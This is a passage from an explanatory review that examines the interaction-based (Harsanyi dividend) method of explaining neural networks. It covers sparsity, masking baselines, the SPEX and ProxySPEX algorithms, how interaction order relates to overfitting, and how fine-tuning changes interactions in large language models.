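Some of this sparsity must come from the extraction, which looks for the smallest sum of effects. It chooses 2,048 effects to match 1,024 scores, and a problem of this form always has a solution in which at least half of the effects are zero. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* describes how the lab also tuned the baseline values to make the effects sparser. But neither the extraction nor the tuning guarantees a list of fewer than 80 effects, and random scores would not produce one. As a rough comparison, if 1,024 random scores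 are split into 1,024 independent components, the 100 largest account for only about 43 percent of the variation. A choice between AND and OR terms would raise that figure, but hardly to 99.7 percent. Trained networks clearly respond to masking in a more orderly way than chance would produce.

That order could be simple. Ten variables have 10 single effects and 45 pairs, so a model with only these has 55 terms. This is fewer than the 100 that the lab kept in its test of fit or the 79.1 salient interactions at the top of its range. The bottom of the range, 10.2, is about the number of input variables, so a network with that few interactions may do little more than add up the effects of single words.

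Zhang and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, an ordinary regression with all 55 terms. If that regression fitted almost as well as the lab's 100 terms, the result would mainly show that networks respond smoothly to masking. A much worse fit would be good evidence that particular larger combinations matter.

Suppose a network's score were the square of the number of words in place, divided by 100. Each single word would have an effect of 0.01, each pair an effect of 0.02, and larger sets none. The averages would be monotonic and smooth, no effects would cancel, and 55 terms would fit perfectly. The theorem would correctly classify this network as sparse, even though its score would depend only on how many words were in place and not on what any combination of them meant.

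### Do the same interactions recur?

The lab has long known about this kind of doubt. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* raises the possibility that an interaction is "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. It answers that real concepts should recur in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task, and should usually push the classification in the same direction.

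The lab tests the first of these by compiling a dictionary of the interactions that are most often salient within a category and measuring what share of each input's salient interactions it covers. In the 2026 version, a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 percent of the salient interactions in 50 CelebA faces with glasses and 68.7 percent in the 100 ShapeNet motorbikes. Each face or motorbike had nine parts, marked by hand so that the same part, such as the nose, matched across inputs. A random dictionary of 100 would cover only about 10 percent, because there were 1,024 possible effects.

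A random dictionary is a weak baseline, however. Nine parts have 9 single effects and 36 pairs, which makes 81 entries even if every pair has both an AND and an OR version. All of these fit into the dictionary, so if most salient interactions are singles and pairs, it will cover them whether or not they are specific to glasses or motorbikes. A dictionary compiled from a different category would be a stricter control. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention holding out any inputs when compiling the dictionary.

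The comparison between networks has a similar problem. In the 2023 experiments, between 50 and 95 percent of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network, with more overlap among the stronger ones. For random lists of the same length, the overlap was usually below 5 percent. But the random lists were drawn from all possible sets of variables, most of which are mid-sized. With ten variables, two random lists of 40 sets would overlap by 4 percent if drawn from all 1,023 sets, and by 73 percent if drawn from only the 55 singles and pairs. Random sets of the same sizes as the real ones would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to the task.

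To test direction, the lab counted how often each interaction had the same sign across inputs in a category. The average was usually above 80 percent, and the minimum possible is 50 percent. The network that only counts words would pass this test, since all its effects are positive. It would also pass the other tests, because the same 55 effects would appear in every input and in every network of its kind.

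Better evidence comes from experiments in which the lab corrupted the training data. It trained small networks to locate a device from wifi signal strength, and gave a growing share of the training examples random labels. As that share grew, the dictionary covered less of each input's list and the signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. Universal matching holds in all these networks, so recurrence and consistent signs depend on whether the data contain a regularity that the network can learn, rather than following from the arithmetic alone.

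In another experiment, the lab recoloured pictures so that birds were always blue and backgrounds always red. Networks trained on these pictures relied much less on interactions between several image regions than networks trained on the originals did. This is expected if colour alone is enough to give the answer.

### What the lab means by "symbolic"

The experiments support the claim that interactions partly reflect what a network has learned. Whether these interactions are symbolic concepts depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues say that symbolic concepts emerge when a model's inference can be represented, with low approximation error, as the detection of a small number of concepts, where each concept is by definition a Harsanyi dividend. Under this definition, proving sparsity also proves that symbolic concepts emerge. In ordinary usage, a concept has a meaning that a system can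 apply in new situations. The theorem doesn't address this, since a network that counts words would also qualify as symbolic.

The lab's wording has varied. The ICLR title does not use "symbolic concepts", while the 2026 title has "symbolic patterns". The 2023 paper on whether networks encode such concepts concedes that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network. The 2026 paper calls them primitive inference patterns, but its discussion says the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN [artificial neural network] models". It describes the method as projecting the network's actual patterns onto the space of interactions.

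This concession brings the lab closer to Rudin than its reply to her suggests. She proposes that researchers stop calling approximations of a black box "explanations" and call them summaries of its predictions instead. A list of interactions is an accurate summary of how one output changes under masking. Whether it counts as short depends on how many items a reader can handle. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle seven items at once, plus or minus two, and the lab's lists average between 10 and 79 interactions.

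## How far do the results depend on masking, on the choice of words and on computing cost?

Each additional input variable doubles the number of runs needed, from 1,024 for ten words to about a million for 20 and more than a billion for 30. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports an average of 30 to 50 seconds to compute all the interactions on one input. If ten words take 40 seconds, 20 words would take about 11 hours and 30 words about 16 months.

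Zhang and colleagues reached this limit with their image grid of 25 blocks, which has about 34 million masked states. To check whether the average score rises as less of a picture is masked, they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 larger ones, which cut the number of states to 8,192. To extract interactions, they avoided the problem by masking only the ten blocks or phrases they had selected.

### What a selection of ten leaves out

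The "fully masked" picture in these experiments still shows 15 of its 25 blocks, and this changes the meaning of every AND effect. For a set S of chosen variables,

reported I(S) = Σ I(S ∪ R), summed over all subsets R of the variables that are never masked.

The effects on the right are those that a calculation with all 25 blocks would give. Each reported number is the sum of 2^15, or 32,768, of these effects. In the earlier example with the words a, b and c, if c always stays in place, the pair a and b has an effect of 1.2 instead of 1.0, because it includes the 0.2 that belongs to all three words. The three-word interaction is then missing from the list, so the reported order can be too low. Effects that involve only unselected variables are added to the constant.

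Universal matching can't reveal whether an important word was left out, since it holds for any choice of words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views* defends selecting only some words on the ground that language models usually rely on a few salient pieces of text, and that fewer than ten are often enough. One of its example prompts, about health officials who recommend face masks, ends with "in all public", and the model continues with "settings". None of the listed interactions contains "in all", although these words probably help the model predict "settings". Masking each unselected word in turn would show whether the selection had missed something important, and would take only one extra run per word.

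The same example treats "KF94 masks" as one variable but "N95" and "KN95" as two separate variables. Merging words removes any interaction between them. If a and b formed a single phrase, that phrase would have an effect of 1.3, and the interaction of 1.0 would disappear. An interaction's order, which the lab uses to measure complexity, therefore depends on how the researcher divides the text.

### What stands in for a missing word

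Ordinary training never puts a baseline vector in the middle of a sentence, so when one replaces a word, the network's score may fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because the word is missing. With three-dimensional shapes, Zhang and colleagues mask a part by moving all its points to the centre of the object. Masking a motorbike's front wheel this way leaves the wheel's points in the input, so the result is not quite the same as a motorbike without a front wheel.

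Different baseline values also give different interactions. Suppose a network simply multiplies two inputs, whose values are 2 and 3:

| Baseline values | Effect of first input | Effect of second input | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 12 | −6 |

Each row matches all four masked states once the score of the fully masked input is added, but the pair's effect is positive in the first two rows and negative in the third. The change of sign matters because the lab's other tests count how often an interaction keeps the same sign.

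*Learning to Understand* mentions one alternative, which is to average the score over plausible values of the missing variables. The network then receives more natural inputs, but a variable it ignores can appear to affect the score. For example, a program might use a defendant's age and ignore the criminal record. If the researcher hides the age and estimates it from the record, a longer record changes the estimate and therefore the score. The record then seems to matter, which is the mistake Rudin found in the analysis of COMPAS. A fixed baseline avoids this mistake but produces unnatural inputs, and no stand-in avoids both problems.

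Another weakness of Shapley values is that they can be poor predictors of a network's output on masked inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that predictions made from the word scores of SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, can have an R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the average output every time. This doesn't make Shapley values wrong, because they divide the credit for one complete input and aren't fitted to predict anything else. But a user who reads a heatmap as a forecast of what will happen when certain words are removed will often be misled. Interactions predict these outputs better, though they also depend on the network's scores on masked inputs.

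Zhang's lab has responded to the baseline problem by learning baseline values that make the effects sparser. Sparsity is a questionable test of whether a value carries no information, because if the baseline equals the input itself, masking changes nothing and every effect is zero, the sparsest possible result. The researcher must therefore also choose how far the values may move. It would be more convincing to repeat the extraction with several reasonable baselines and keep only the interactions that appear every time. The lab doesn't always learn the values; its 2023 network, HarsanyiNet, uses zero.

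### A network built from interactions

HarsanyiNet avoids the exponential cost by changing the network. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, designed it so that each internal unit computes one AND interaction:

1. Each unit selects a set of units in the previous layer, or input variables if it is in the first layer. The network learns this selection during training.
2. The unit takes a weighted sum of their values, but outputs zero if any of them is zero. It also outputs zero if the sum is negative.
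3. The unit therefore depends on a known set of input variables, and masking any one of them switches it off.
4. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units.

Each unit's contribution to the output is then part of the dividend of its set of variables. Splitting each contribution equally among those variables and summing each variable's shares over all units gives exact Shapley values from a single run.

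The researchers compared HarsanyiNet's Shapley values with a full calculation and found only rounding errors, of about 10^−8 to 10^−7. They could check only small cases, with up to 16 variables. For images, they masked 12 chosen variables and left the rest in place. HarsanyiNet classified 99.2 percent of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly and 89.3 percent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. An earlier network that also gives exact Shapley values, but allows interactions among only a few variables, scored 40.2 and 20.5 percent on the same two datasets.

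HarsanyiNet is sparse by design. The version for tabular data has three layers of 100 units, so it can't contain more than 300 interactions. This design is close to what Rudin recommends, although few people could read 300 interactions. HarsanyiNet doesn't help with an existing language model, because developers would have to train a new one with this architecture. Chen and colleagues tested HarsanyiNet only on small image and tabular datasets.

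### Finding the strong interactions without trying every mask

*Reconciling Contradictory Views* points to three faster methods for existing language models. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed all three independently of SJTU, with a co-author at Santa Barbara on the first two.

*Learning to Understand* assumes that only K of the dividends are non-zero. The researcher runs the network on a small, chosen collection of masked states and applies the dividend formula to the resulting scores. Each result is the sum of the dividends in a known group of sets. If non-zero dividends are rare, many groups contain only one, and some extra runs identify the words it belongs to. The algorithm then uses a second collection of masks, which groups the sets differently, and subtracts the dividends it already knows. If a sum is 1.2 and a known dividend accounts for 1.0, the remaining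 0.2 may belong to a single unknown set, which the algorithm can then identify. It repeats this until no non-zero remainder is left.

The number of runs grows in proportion to K · n for n inputs, or to K · t · log n if no interaction involves more than t of them. Going from 100 to 200 inputs doubles the number of runs in the first case and raises it by about 15 percent in the second. The guarantees hold for very large n and assume that the non-zero interactions are scattered at random. The basic version also requires all other dividends to be exactly zero, but a more robust version tolerates some noise.

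In three trained models with about 20 inputs each, an almost perfect fit required a few thousand dividends. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly one million possible, but far more than the 10 to 79 salient effects that Zhang's lab reports for ten variables. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the Berkeley group used only AND effects and measured fit instead of setting a threshold. Still, the difference suggests that the lab's lists are short partly because it uses so few variables.

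*Reconciling Contradictory Views* presents this method as a practical remedy, but its inventors, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), later reported in *SPEX* that it fails in practice because the dividend formula amplifies noise. They replaced dividends with Fourier coefficients. A set's coefficient is, up to its sign, half the difference between the average score when an even number of the set's words is masked and the average score when an odd number is masked. Random errors tend to cancel in these averages, so with ten words the error in a coefficient is about one thirty-second of the error in a single score.

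SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, which is normally used to repair damaged messages. The sign changes of a coefficient across these masks show which words belong to its set, and a decoder can read them even if noise has corrupted some. The algorithm then subtracts what it has found and continues, as in the earlier method. Finally, it uses the resulting formula to identify the important interactions, and can convert the coefficients to AND effects.

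SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs and can handle about 1,000 inputs. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. SPEX reproduced the model's scores on 10,000 new random masks per text up to about 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score single words. This is a stronger test than universal matching because the algorithm had not used those masks. One dataset marks the sentences that a person needs to answer each question. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

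SPEX needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, and asked whether one should refrain from pulling the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", had a joint effect that pushed the model away from the correct answer. This is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

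ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by about another factor of ten. It runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough to keep the quality of the fit. The result can also be converted into AND effects and into the OR effects that Li and Zhang defined. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in runs, at about three times for film reviews and five times for captioned images.

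The trees work well because strong interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. When a set of words had a large coefficient, more than 80 percent of the subsets with one word removed did too. The trees did poorly on a function that Butler and colleagues simulated, which had ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones. They would probably also do poorly on the parity task from Zhang's lab, which has the same structure.

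Another independent tool, the software package shapiq, computes Shapley values and several kinds of interaction. It is useful for small problems, but, according to Kang and colleagues, its 2024 benchmarks included no dataset with more than 20 inputs.

SPEX and ProxySPEX largely remove the need to choose ten words. A researcher can make every word of a review a variable, so no unmasked background words distort the effects. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as one variable. The Berkeley group used words for film reviews and whole sentences for one of the question-answering datasets. Both methods also still depend on masking, and replace each missing word with a placeholder for an unknown word.

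Longer inputs may make this problem worse. If each of 300 words has an even chance of being masked, nearly every masked review keeps between 125 and 175 of them. A good fit on such texts doesn't guarantee a good fit on a review that lacks only two or three words. Butler and colleagues partly address this with a separate test, in which they removed the words each method ranked as most influential. Removing the words ranked highest by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those ranked highest by a method without interactions.

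They also applied ProxySPEX to a case that needs no baseline. The variables were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the score was a network's margin of confidence on one test image. Other researchers had already trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images. A network trained without an image has never seen it, so nothing has to stand in for it. When a word is removed from a sentence, by contrast, the model still has to process whatever is left in its place. ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images whose combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as well as images that helped only in combination.

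## Does the complexity of interactions explain why networks generalize or overfit?

A network generalizes if it does well on examples it did not see in training, and overfits if it picks up peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Developers watch for overfitting by comparing the network's average error on the training examples (the training loss) with its average error on other examples (the test loss). A growing gap between the two is the usual sign of overfitting, but it doesn't show what the network has learned wrongly.

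Zhang's lab reasons that a network generalizes as well as its interactions do, because the interaction effects add up to the output. It argues that low-order interactions, which involve only a few words or image regions, usually carry over to new data, while high-order ones often don't. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this case in detail in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*. They acknowledge the common belief that complex patterns overfit more, and try to support it with a measurable kind of complexity.

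### Three ways to test an interaction

The most direct test compares interactions on training examples with interactions on test examples. For each category and order, Zhou and colleagues average each interaction's effect over the training examples and over the test examples. They split each average into positive and negative parts, and pair the size of each training part with that of the matching test part. The overlap is the sum of the smaller values in each pair divided by the sum of the larger values. Suppose two interactions have average effects of 0.4 and 0.1 in training, and 0.3 and −0.1 in testing. The first adds 0.3 to the sum of smaller values and 0.4 to the sum of larger values. The second changes sign, so it adds 0 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent.

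In networks trained on census records, television news and handwritten digits, the overlap was usually lower for high orders. Some of this decline may come from noise rather than generalization, because high-order dividends are noisier and their averages therefore differ between any two batches of examples. Comparing two halves of the training data would show how much noise contributes. Measuring overlap also requires each variable to mean the same thing in every example. Census columns do, but the same image patch may show a wing in one photograph and sky in another.

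He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, point out that searching many test examples for each interaction takes too much computation. They instead train a second network, the baseline model, on the test examples. An interaction in the first network counts as generalizable if it is also salient in the baseline model, on the same input and with the same sign. This assumes that the baseline model has learned the interactions present in the test data.

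In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to the image classifier VGG-16. They split the training images of the Tiny-ImageNet dataset in half and trained one copy of the network on each half. After 256 passes through the data, more than 70 percent of the first-order effect in the first network was generalizable, compared with 32.75 percent of the sixth-order effect. The figure was 42.7 percent for positive effects and 31.6 percent for negative ones, so more than half of the total effect was not generalizable. Positive and negative effects that fail the test can cancel each other out on the complete image, so this doesn't mean that half of the network's classifications are accidental.

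The third method compares two separately developed language models on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of models and found the most agreement at orders one and two. They drew no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where there were very few interactions. Neither model in a pair was trained on designated test data, so the comparison shows whether models learn the same interactions, and only indirectly whether those interactions generalize.

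### What agreement between networks can prove

An interaction that appears in both VGG-16 networks is unlikely to be a quirk of one half of the images, but it could still reflect a bias in the collection that both halves come from. If most photographs of some bird show it over water, both networks can learn to rely on the water, and the interaction will count as generalizable even though it would fail on a photograph of that bird in a tree. The two networks also have the same architecture, and the researchers mask their inputs in the same way, so a shared reaction to blank patches would also count as generalizable.

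Disagreement is harder to interpret, as the lab's experiments on random starting values show. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, call an input "confusing" for a network if the average order of its interactions, weighted by their strength, is high. They trained two image classifiers on the same photographs, from different random starting values. The classifiers were about equally accurate but had completely different sets of confusing images. In another experiment, they copied the first layer of a trained network into two networks, then trained only the other layers, using different images for each network. The two networks had similar confusing images. Changing the later layers or the architecture made much less difference.

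A high-order interaction can therefore be missing from the baseline model because that model started from different random numbers, even if the data support the interaction equally well. Training a third VGG-16 on the first half of the images, from a new random start, would help to separate the effect of the random start from the effect of the data. If this network shared only about a third of the sixth-order effect with the first, then 32.75 percent would be close to the most that any second network could reach, and we could learn little from that figure about new data.

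The chance level also differs between orders. If nearly all single-patch effects are salient in both networks, half of them would agree in sign if the signs were random, and more if most were positive in both. The 70 percent figure is not far above this. Sixth-order interactions are much rarer, so two random lists would share only a few percent of them. Relative to chance, the sixth-order result may be more impressive than the single-patch result. Both figures are also somewhat too high if the extraction favours interactions that both networks share, as an earlier method from the lab does.

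### Why larger combinations are less stable

Zhou and colleagues trace the weakness of high orders to their sensitivity to noise. In the simplest case, an interaction's effect is proportional to the product of its variables' distances from their baseline values. Let s be the size of the random noise in each variable, as a fraction of that distance. For an interaction of order k, the variance of the effect relative to its squared average is

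(1 + s²)^k − 1.

If s is 0.5, this is 0.25 for one variable and about 2.8 for six. If s is 0.1, it is 0.01 for one variable and about 0.06 for six. With little noise, then, the variance grows roughly in proportion to the order. In the trained networks the researchers tested, the variance rose roughly exponentially. High-order effects were also more likely to change sign under adversarial perturbations.

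A network can be sensitive to noise and still generalize. For example, a program that checks a six-character password must react to a change in any one character, and doing so gives the correct result for every new password someone types.

The researchers' experiment with wrong labels bears more directly on overfitting. They trained three kinds of image classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 30 percent of the training labels deliberately wrong. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions and took longer to learn the low-order ones. This is good evidence that networks use high-order interactions to memorize exceptions. That is plausible, because to label one cat image "truck", a network must tell it apart from all the similar cats, which may require many patches at once. The experiment doesn't show that high-order interactions are always memorized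 exceptions.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network on a task that required a single AND interaction among ten on-off inputs. The network usually learned a low-order target directly. For a high-order target, it first learned a mixture of low-order interactions, then higher-order ones, and later removed the early mistakes. The researchers take this as another reason why high-order interactions generalize poorly. But the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so the experiment could not test generalization to unseen inputs. It shows that high-order interactions are slow to learn, and that a network can learn one correctly if the task requires it.

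### Two phases of training

Zhang and Lin reported in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (May 2024) that the orders of interactions change in a regular way during training. Later that year, Ren, Zhang and colleagues presented a mathematical account of this change at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. They tracked networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits, film reviews and three-dimensional shapes.

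An untrained network has random parameters, and most of its interaction strength lies at the middle orders, so a plot of strength by order is shaped like a spindle. This is partly because more interactions are possible at those orders. Ten variables, for example, form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders shrink almost to nothing while the low orders grow. In the second phase, the network gradually adds interactions of higher and higher order. This phase begins at about the time a gap appears between training and test loss.

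Ren and colleagues divide these strengths by the average strength over all orders, because a network's outputs grow enormously during training. The share of high orders can therefore fall because the low orders grew faster.

### How the proof works

In the proof, each set of variables T has a switch, which is 1 if all of T is in place and 0 otherwise, and its interaction effect is a weight w(T). Ren and colleagues then make three simplifications:

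1. They replace training with a linear regression, in which the network adjusts the weights to reproduce its own final outputs on all masked states.
2. They assume that noise in the parameters disturbs each switch independently, with variance 2^|T| · σ². This variance doubles with each additional variable.
3. They assume that σ² falls as training proceeds.

At any given noise level, the best weights minimize

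average squared error + σ² · Σ 2^|T| · w(T)².

Statisticians call this ridge regression. The second term penalizes large weights, with a penalty 32 times as heavy for a six-variable interaction as for a single variable. A six-variable interaction is also active in only one of every 64 masked states, so leaving it out reduces accuracy only slightly. When σ² is large, the best solution therefore consists mainly of low-order interactions. As σ² falls, high-order interactions make up more of the solution, and at zero noise the weights equal those of the finished network. Ren and colleagues illustrate this steady shift with calculations for several numbers of variables.

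The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Ren and colleagues motivate it with a lemma showing that random errors in the network's output produce errors in each interaction with variance 2^|T| · σ², whatever the interaction's weight. Such errors would add the same constant to the loss for every choice of weights, so the best weights would be the final ones from the start, and there would be no second phase. The penalty appears only because they attach the noise to the switches, where a larger weight magnifies it. This may be a reasonable model of noisy parameters, but it doesn't follow from the lemma.

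The researchers explain the first phase more loosely. They describe it as a change from the random initial interactions to the best solution under heavy noise, but don't derive how that change happens.

To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers took the weights from the finished network and chose the value of σ² that best fitted each stage of training. The theory matched the networks closely, which is some support for it, because adjusting a single number per stage can't produce every possible curve. But the theory only describes how a network approaches an end point that is already known. It doesn't predict which high-order interactions the network will end up with, or whether they will generalize. A network that was correctly learning a high-order rule would go through the same second phase.

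### Decays, spindles and a third phase

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, study the distribution of interactions across all orders rather than single orders. They hypothesize that generalizable interactions weaken as the order rises, while non-generalizable interactions have a spindle-shaped distribution. In one experiment they added random noise to the parameters of trained image classifiers, and in another they added adversarial perturbations to the images. In both, the changes in the interactions had a spindle-shaped distribution, which grew with the amount of noise.

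The experiment with noisy parameters is weaker evidence than it looks. Most possible sets are mid-sized, so random changes spread over all of them will form a spindle. The interactions that emerged during overfitting also formed a spindle, which is more relevant. However, the researchers measured these interactions as the absolute difference between the distributions before and after overfitting, so a drop in strength also counts as emergence.

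Cheng and colleagues also fitted each network's distribution as the sum of a decaying part and a spindle, using four adjustable parameters. The decaying part comes from the 2024 theory. The spindle follows the number of sets of each size, which implies that the noise has the same average size at every order. In the 2024 proof, however, the variance of the noise doubles with each order. The fit was still good. When they added noise, the spindle grew and the decaying part hardly changed. They say they have found only a general trend, so an interaction in the decaying part may fail to generalize and one in the spindle may generalize.

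He and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, the network removes noisy interactions and learns simple ones that generalize. In the second, it learns more complex interactions that generalize less well, so the test loss still falls but begins to level off. In the third, most new interactions fail to generalize, the gap between training and test loss keeps widening, and the test loss may rise. The added middle phase is a useful correction because it shows that a network can keep improving on new data while its interactions grow more complex, so stopping training when higher-order interactions first appear would be too early.

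### Dropout, adversarial attacks and the middle orders

The lab had linked interactions to overfitting before it developed this account. In a 2021 paper, it argued that dropout reduces overfitting because switching off random units weakens interactions between inputs. This is plausible, since if each input stays on with probability one half, both inputs in a pair stay on a quarter of the time, but all the inputs in a set of six do so only about 1.6 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues cite a later paper that extends the lab's explanation of transferable adversarial attacks to twelve attack methods. They also mention a result that Bayesian networks, whose parameters are random by design, tend to avoid complex interactions.

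The lab also found a "representation bottleneck", meaning that networks have trouble encoding interactions of middling complexity. This seems to conflict with the results above, because Zhou and colleagues counted more salient interactions at the middle orders than at either end. They reply that the bottleneck concerns a different type of interaction, the joint surplus of a pair of inputs while a certain number of others stay in place. That number is the order. In the earlier example, the surplus of the words a and b is 1.0 with c masked (order zero) and 1.2 with c in place (order one). By contrast, the dividends in that example are 1.0 at order two and 0.2 at order three.

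The bottleneck measure also averages over all contexts of the same size. With ten inputs, a pair has one context that contains none of the other eight inputs and 70 that contain four of them. Positive and negative effects are more likely to cancel in an average over 70 contexts, which can produce a dip at middle context sizes.

### Rival accounts of generalization

Other researchers had noticed that networks learn simple things first, which they call simplicity bias. In terms of frequency, they call it spectral bias, meaning that networks usually fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. For masked inputs, the frequency of a Fourier coefficient is the number of words in its set, because the term for a large set changes sign whenever any word in it is masked. The lab's second phase therefore looks like spectral bias, with complexity measured by the number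 of words that interact instead of by frequency. The two measures aren't identical, since an AND interaction among six words has Fourier coefficients of every size up to six. The lab's measure has the advantage of showing which words or patches are involved.

Researchers in a second tradition study the shape of the loss around the final parameters. In a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and many researchers associate flatness with good generalization. This idea may overlap with the interaction-based explanation, since the 2024 proof also relies on noisy parameters suppressing high-order interactions. A known objection is that rescaling a network's layers can change the flatness of a minimum without changing any output. Interactions avoid this problem because they are computed only from the network's outputs, though they also vary with the baseline values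 and with how the researcher divides the input.

Double descent and grokking are harder to explain with the lab's account. In double descent, test error rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again in still larger networks. If high-order interactions cause overfitting, their share should rise and fall with the error. The two-phase and three-phase papers track networks during training and don't test this prediction across network sizes.

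In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. A standard case is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. If each number is one input variable, interactions can have an order of at most two. A memorized table of sums and the general rule both depend on the pair, so order can't distinguish them. Late learning also makes the network generalize here, the reverse of the usual pattern in the lab's experiments.

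### Does order predict overfitting?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues listed the learning dynamics of networks among the unsolved problems of their theory. In 2025, the lab claimed in the subtitle of a journal article, *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025), that interactions explain these dynamics. He et al. go further and call non-generalizable interactions the "direct cause" of the gap between training and test loss.

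Evidence that high-order interactions and the generalization gap rise together during training can't establish that these interactions cause overfitting. A better experiment would penalize high-order interactions during training, hold everything else constant, and test whether the gap shrinks. The lab's dropout paper came closest. It added a training term that weakened interactions between pairs of inputs and reportedly improved performance, but the term did not single out high orders. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues more cautiously described a "strong association" between learning medium- and high-order interactions and overfitting.

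The complexity of interactions could be useful for predicting overfitting even without proof that it causes it. Ren and colleagues suggest tracking the interactions on each training example, treating a rise in high-order interactions as a sign of overfitting, and removing such examples or stopping training on them, but they report no trial of this. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggest that the method would be unreliable for single examples. Some images with many high-order interactions were still classified confidently, and some with a high loss had few interactions of any kind. The set of flagged examples would also change with the random starting values.

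A simple test on held-out data can also show how well a whole network generalizes, and it takes less computation. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers computed interactions for 200 images at each stage of training. With ten variables per image, this takes 204,800 runs of the network, while measuring the loss on all 10,000 of Tiny-ImageNet's validation images takes 10,000. The extra computation would be worthwhile if interactions on the training data alone could be used to rank networks by their later test error. The experiment with wrong labels comes closest to testing this, but its networks differed because their data had been deliberately corrupted. A stricter test would use ordinary networks with different settings and record the predictions before measuring the test loss.

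Any such prediction would also have to account for the task. The parity task from the lab's work on sparsity requires interactions of every order. A network limited to low orders would do no better than chance on it, and if tenth-order interactions appeared, they would be a sign that the network was learning the rule.

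## What has the method found in large language models?

A language model can continue a prompt with any of thousands of tokens, so the researcher has to choose one to explain. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* gives the example of a physics prompt with "acceleration" as the next word. The input variables are words from the prompt, and the score is the log odds of "acceleration". The words "laws", "of" and "motion" have an AND effect of 0.41, which multiplies the odds of "acceleration" by about 1.5.

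The log odds compare one token with all the others combined. A word can therefore raise the score for "acceleration" just by shifting the model's predictions towards physics, which makes unrelated words less likely. The score doesn't show why the model ranked "acceleration" above a related word such as "velocity". For that, a researcher would have to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

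### What fine-tuning removes and adds

The same paper, from May 2026, examines why supervised fine-tuning reliably helps small networks but has mixed effects on large language models. The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on GoEmotions, a dataset for recognizing emotions in text. They also trained the two Qwen2.5 models on legal reasoning data, and Gemma-3-4B on Databricks-Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small number of added ones.

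They then tracked which interactions were salient during training. Interactions that were salient before training count as preserved if they stayed salient throughout, and as removed if they are no longer salient. All other salient interactions count as newly emerged.

Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps (parameter updates), when few new interactions appeared. Afterwards the models lost very few interactions and gained many, mostly of high order. The set of preserved interactions also settled within the first 1,000 steps, and their effects then grew stronger.

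The researchers regard the removed interactions as noise. Most were of high order, and almost none were generalizable, meaning that a second language model didn't encode them with the same sign. Their positive and negative effects also nearly cancelled. The researchers measure cancellation with the ratio

ρ = |sum of the effects| / sum of their absolute values,

which was close to zero for the removed interactions. By contrast, generalizable effects usually made up more than half of the total strength of the preserved interactions.

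Cancellation between effects is poor evidence that they are noise. Suppose that "bad" alone lowers a film review's score by 1, while the interaction between "not" and "bad" raises it by 1.2. Then ρ is 0.2/2.2, or about 9 percent, although both effects are correct and the model needs both to understand the phrase.

The paper uses three tests to show that preserved interactions are the backbone of a model's predictions, but all three depend on the same sum of a group's interaction effects. The first is ρ itself. The second divides the sum by the number of interactions to get their average contribution. The third converts the sum into a probability for the correct token and calculates the loss. If a group's effects cancel, its sum is about zero, so the probability is about one half and the loss about 0.69, whatever the interactions represent. The tests therefore support each other much less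 than three independent experiments would.

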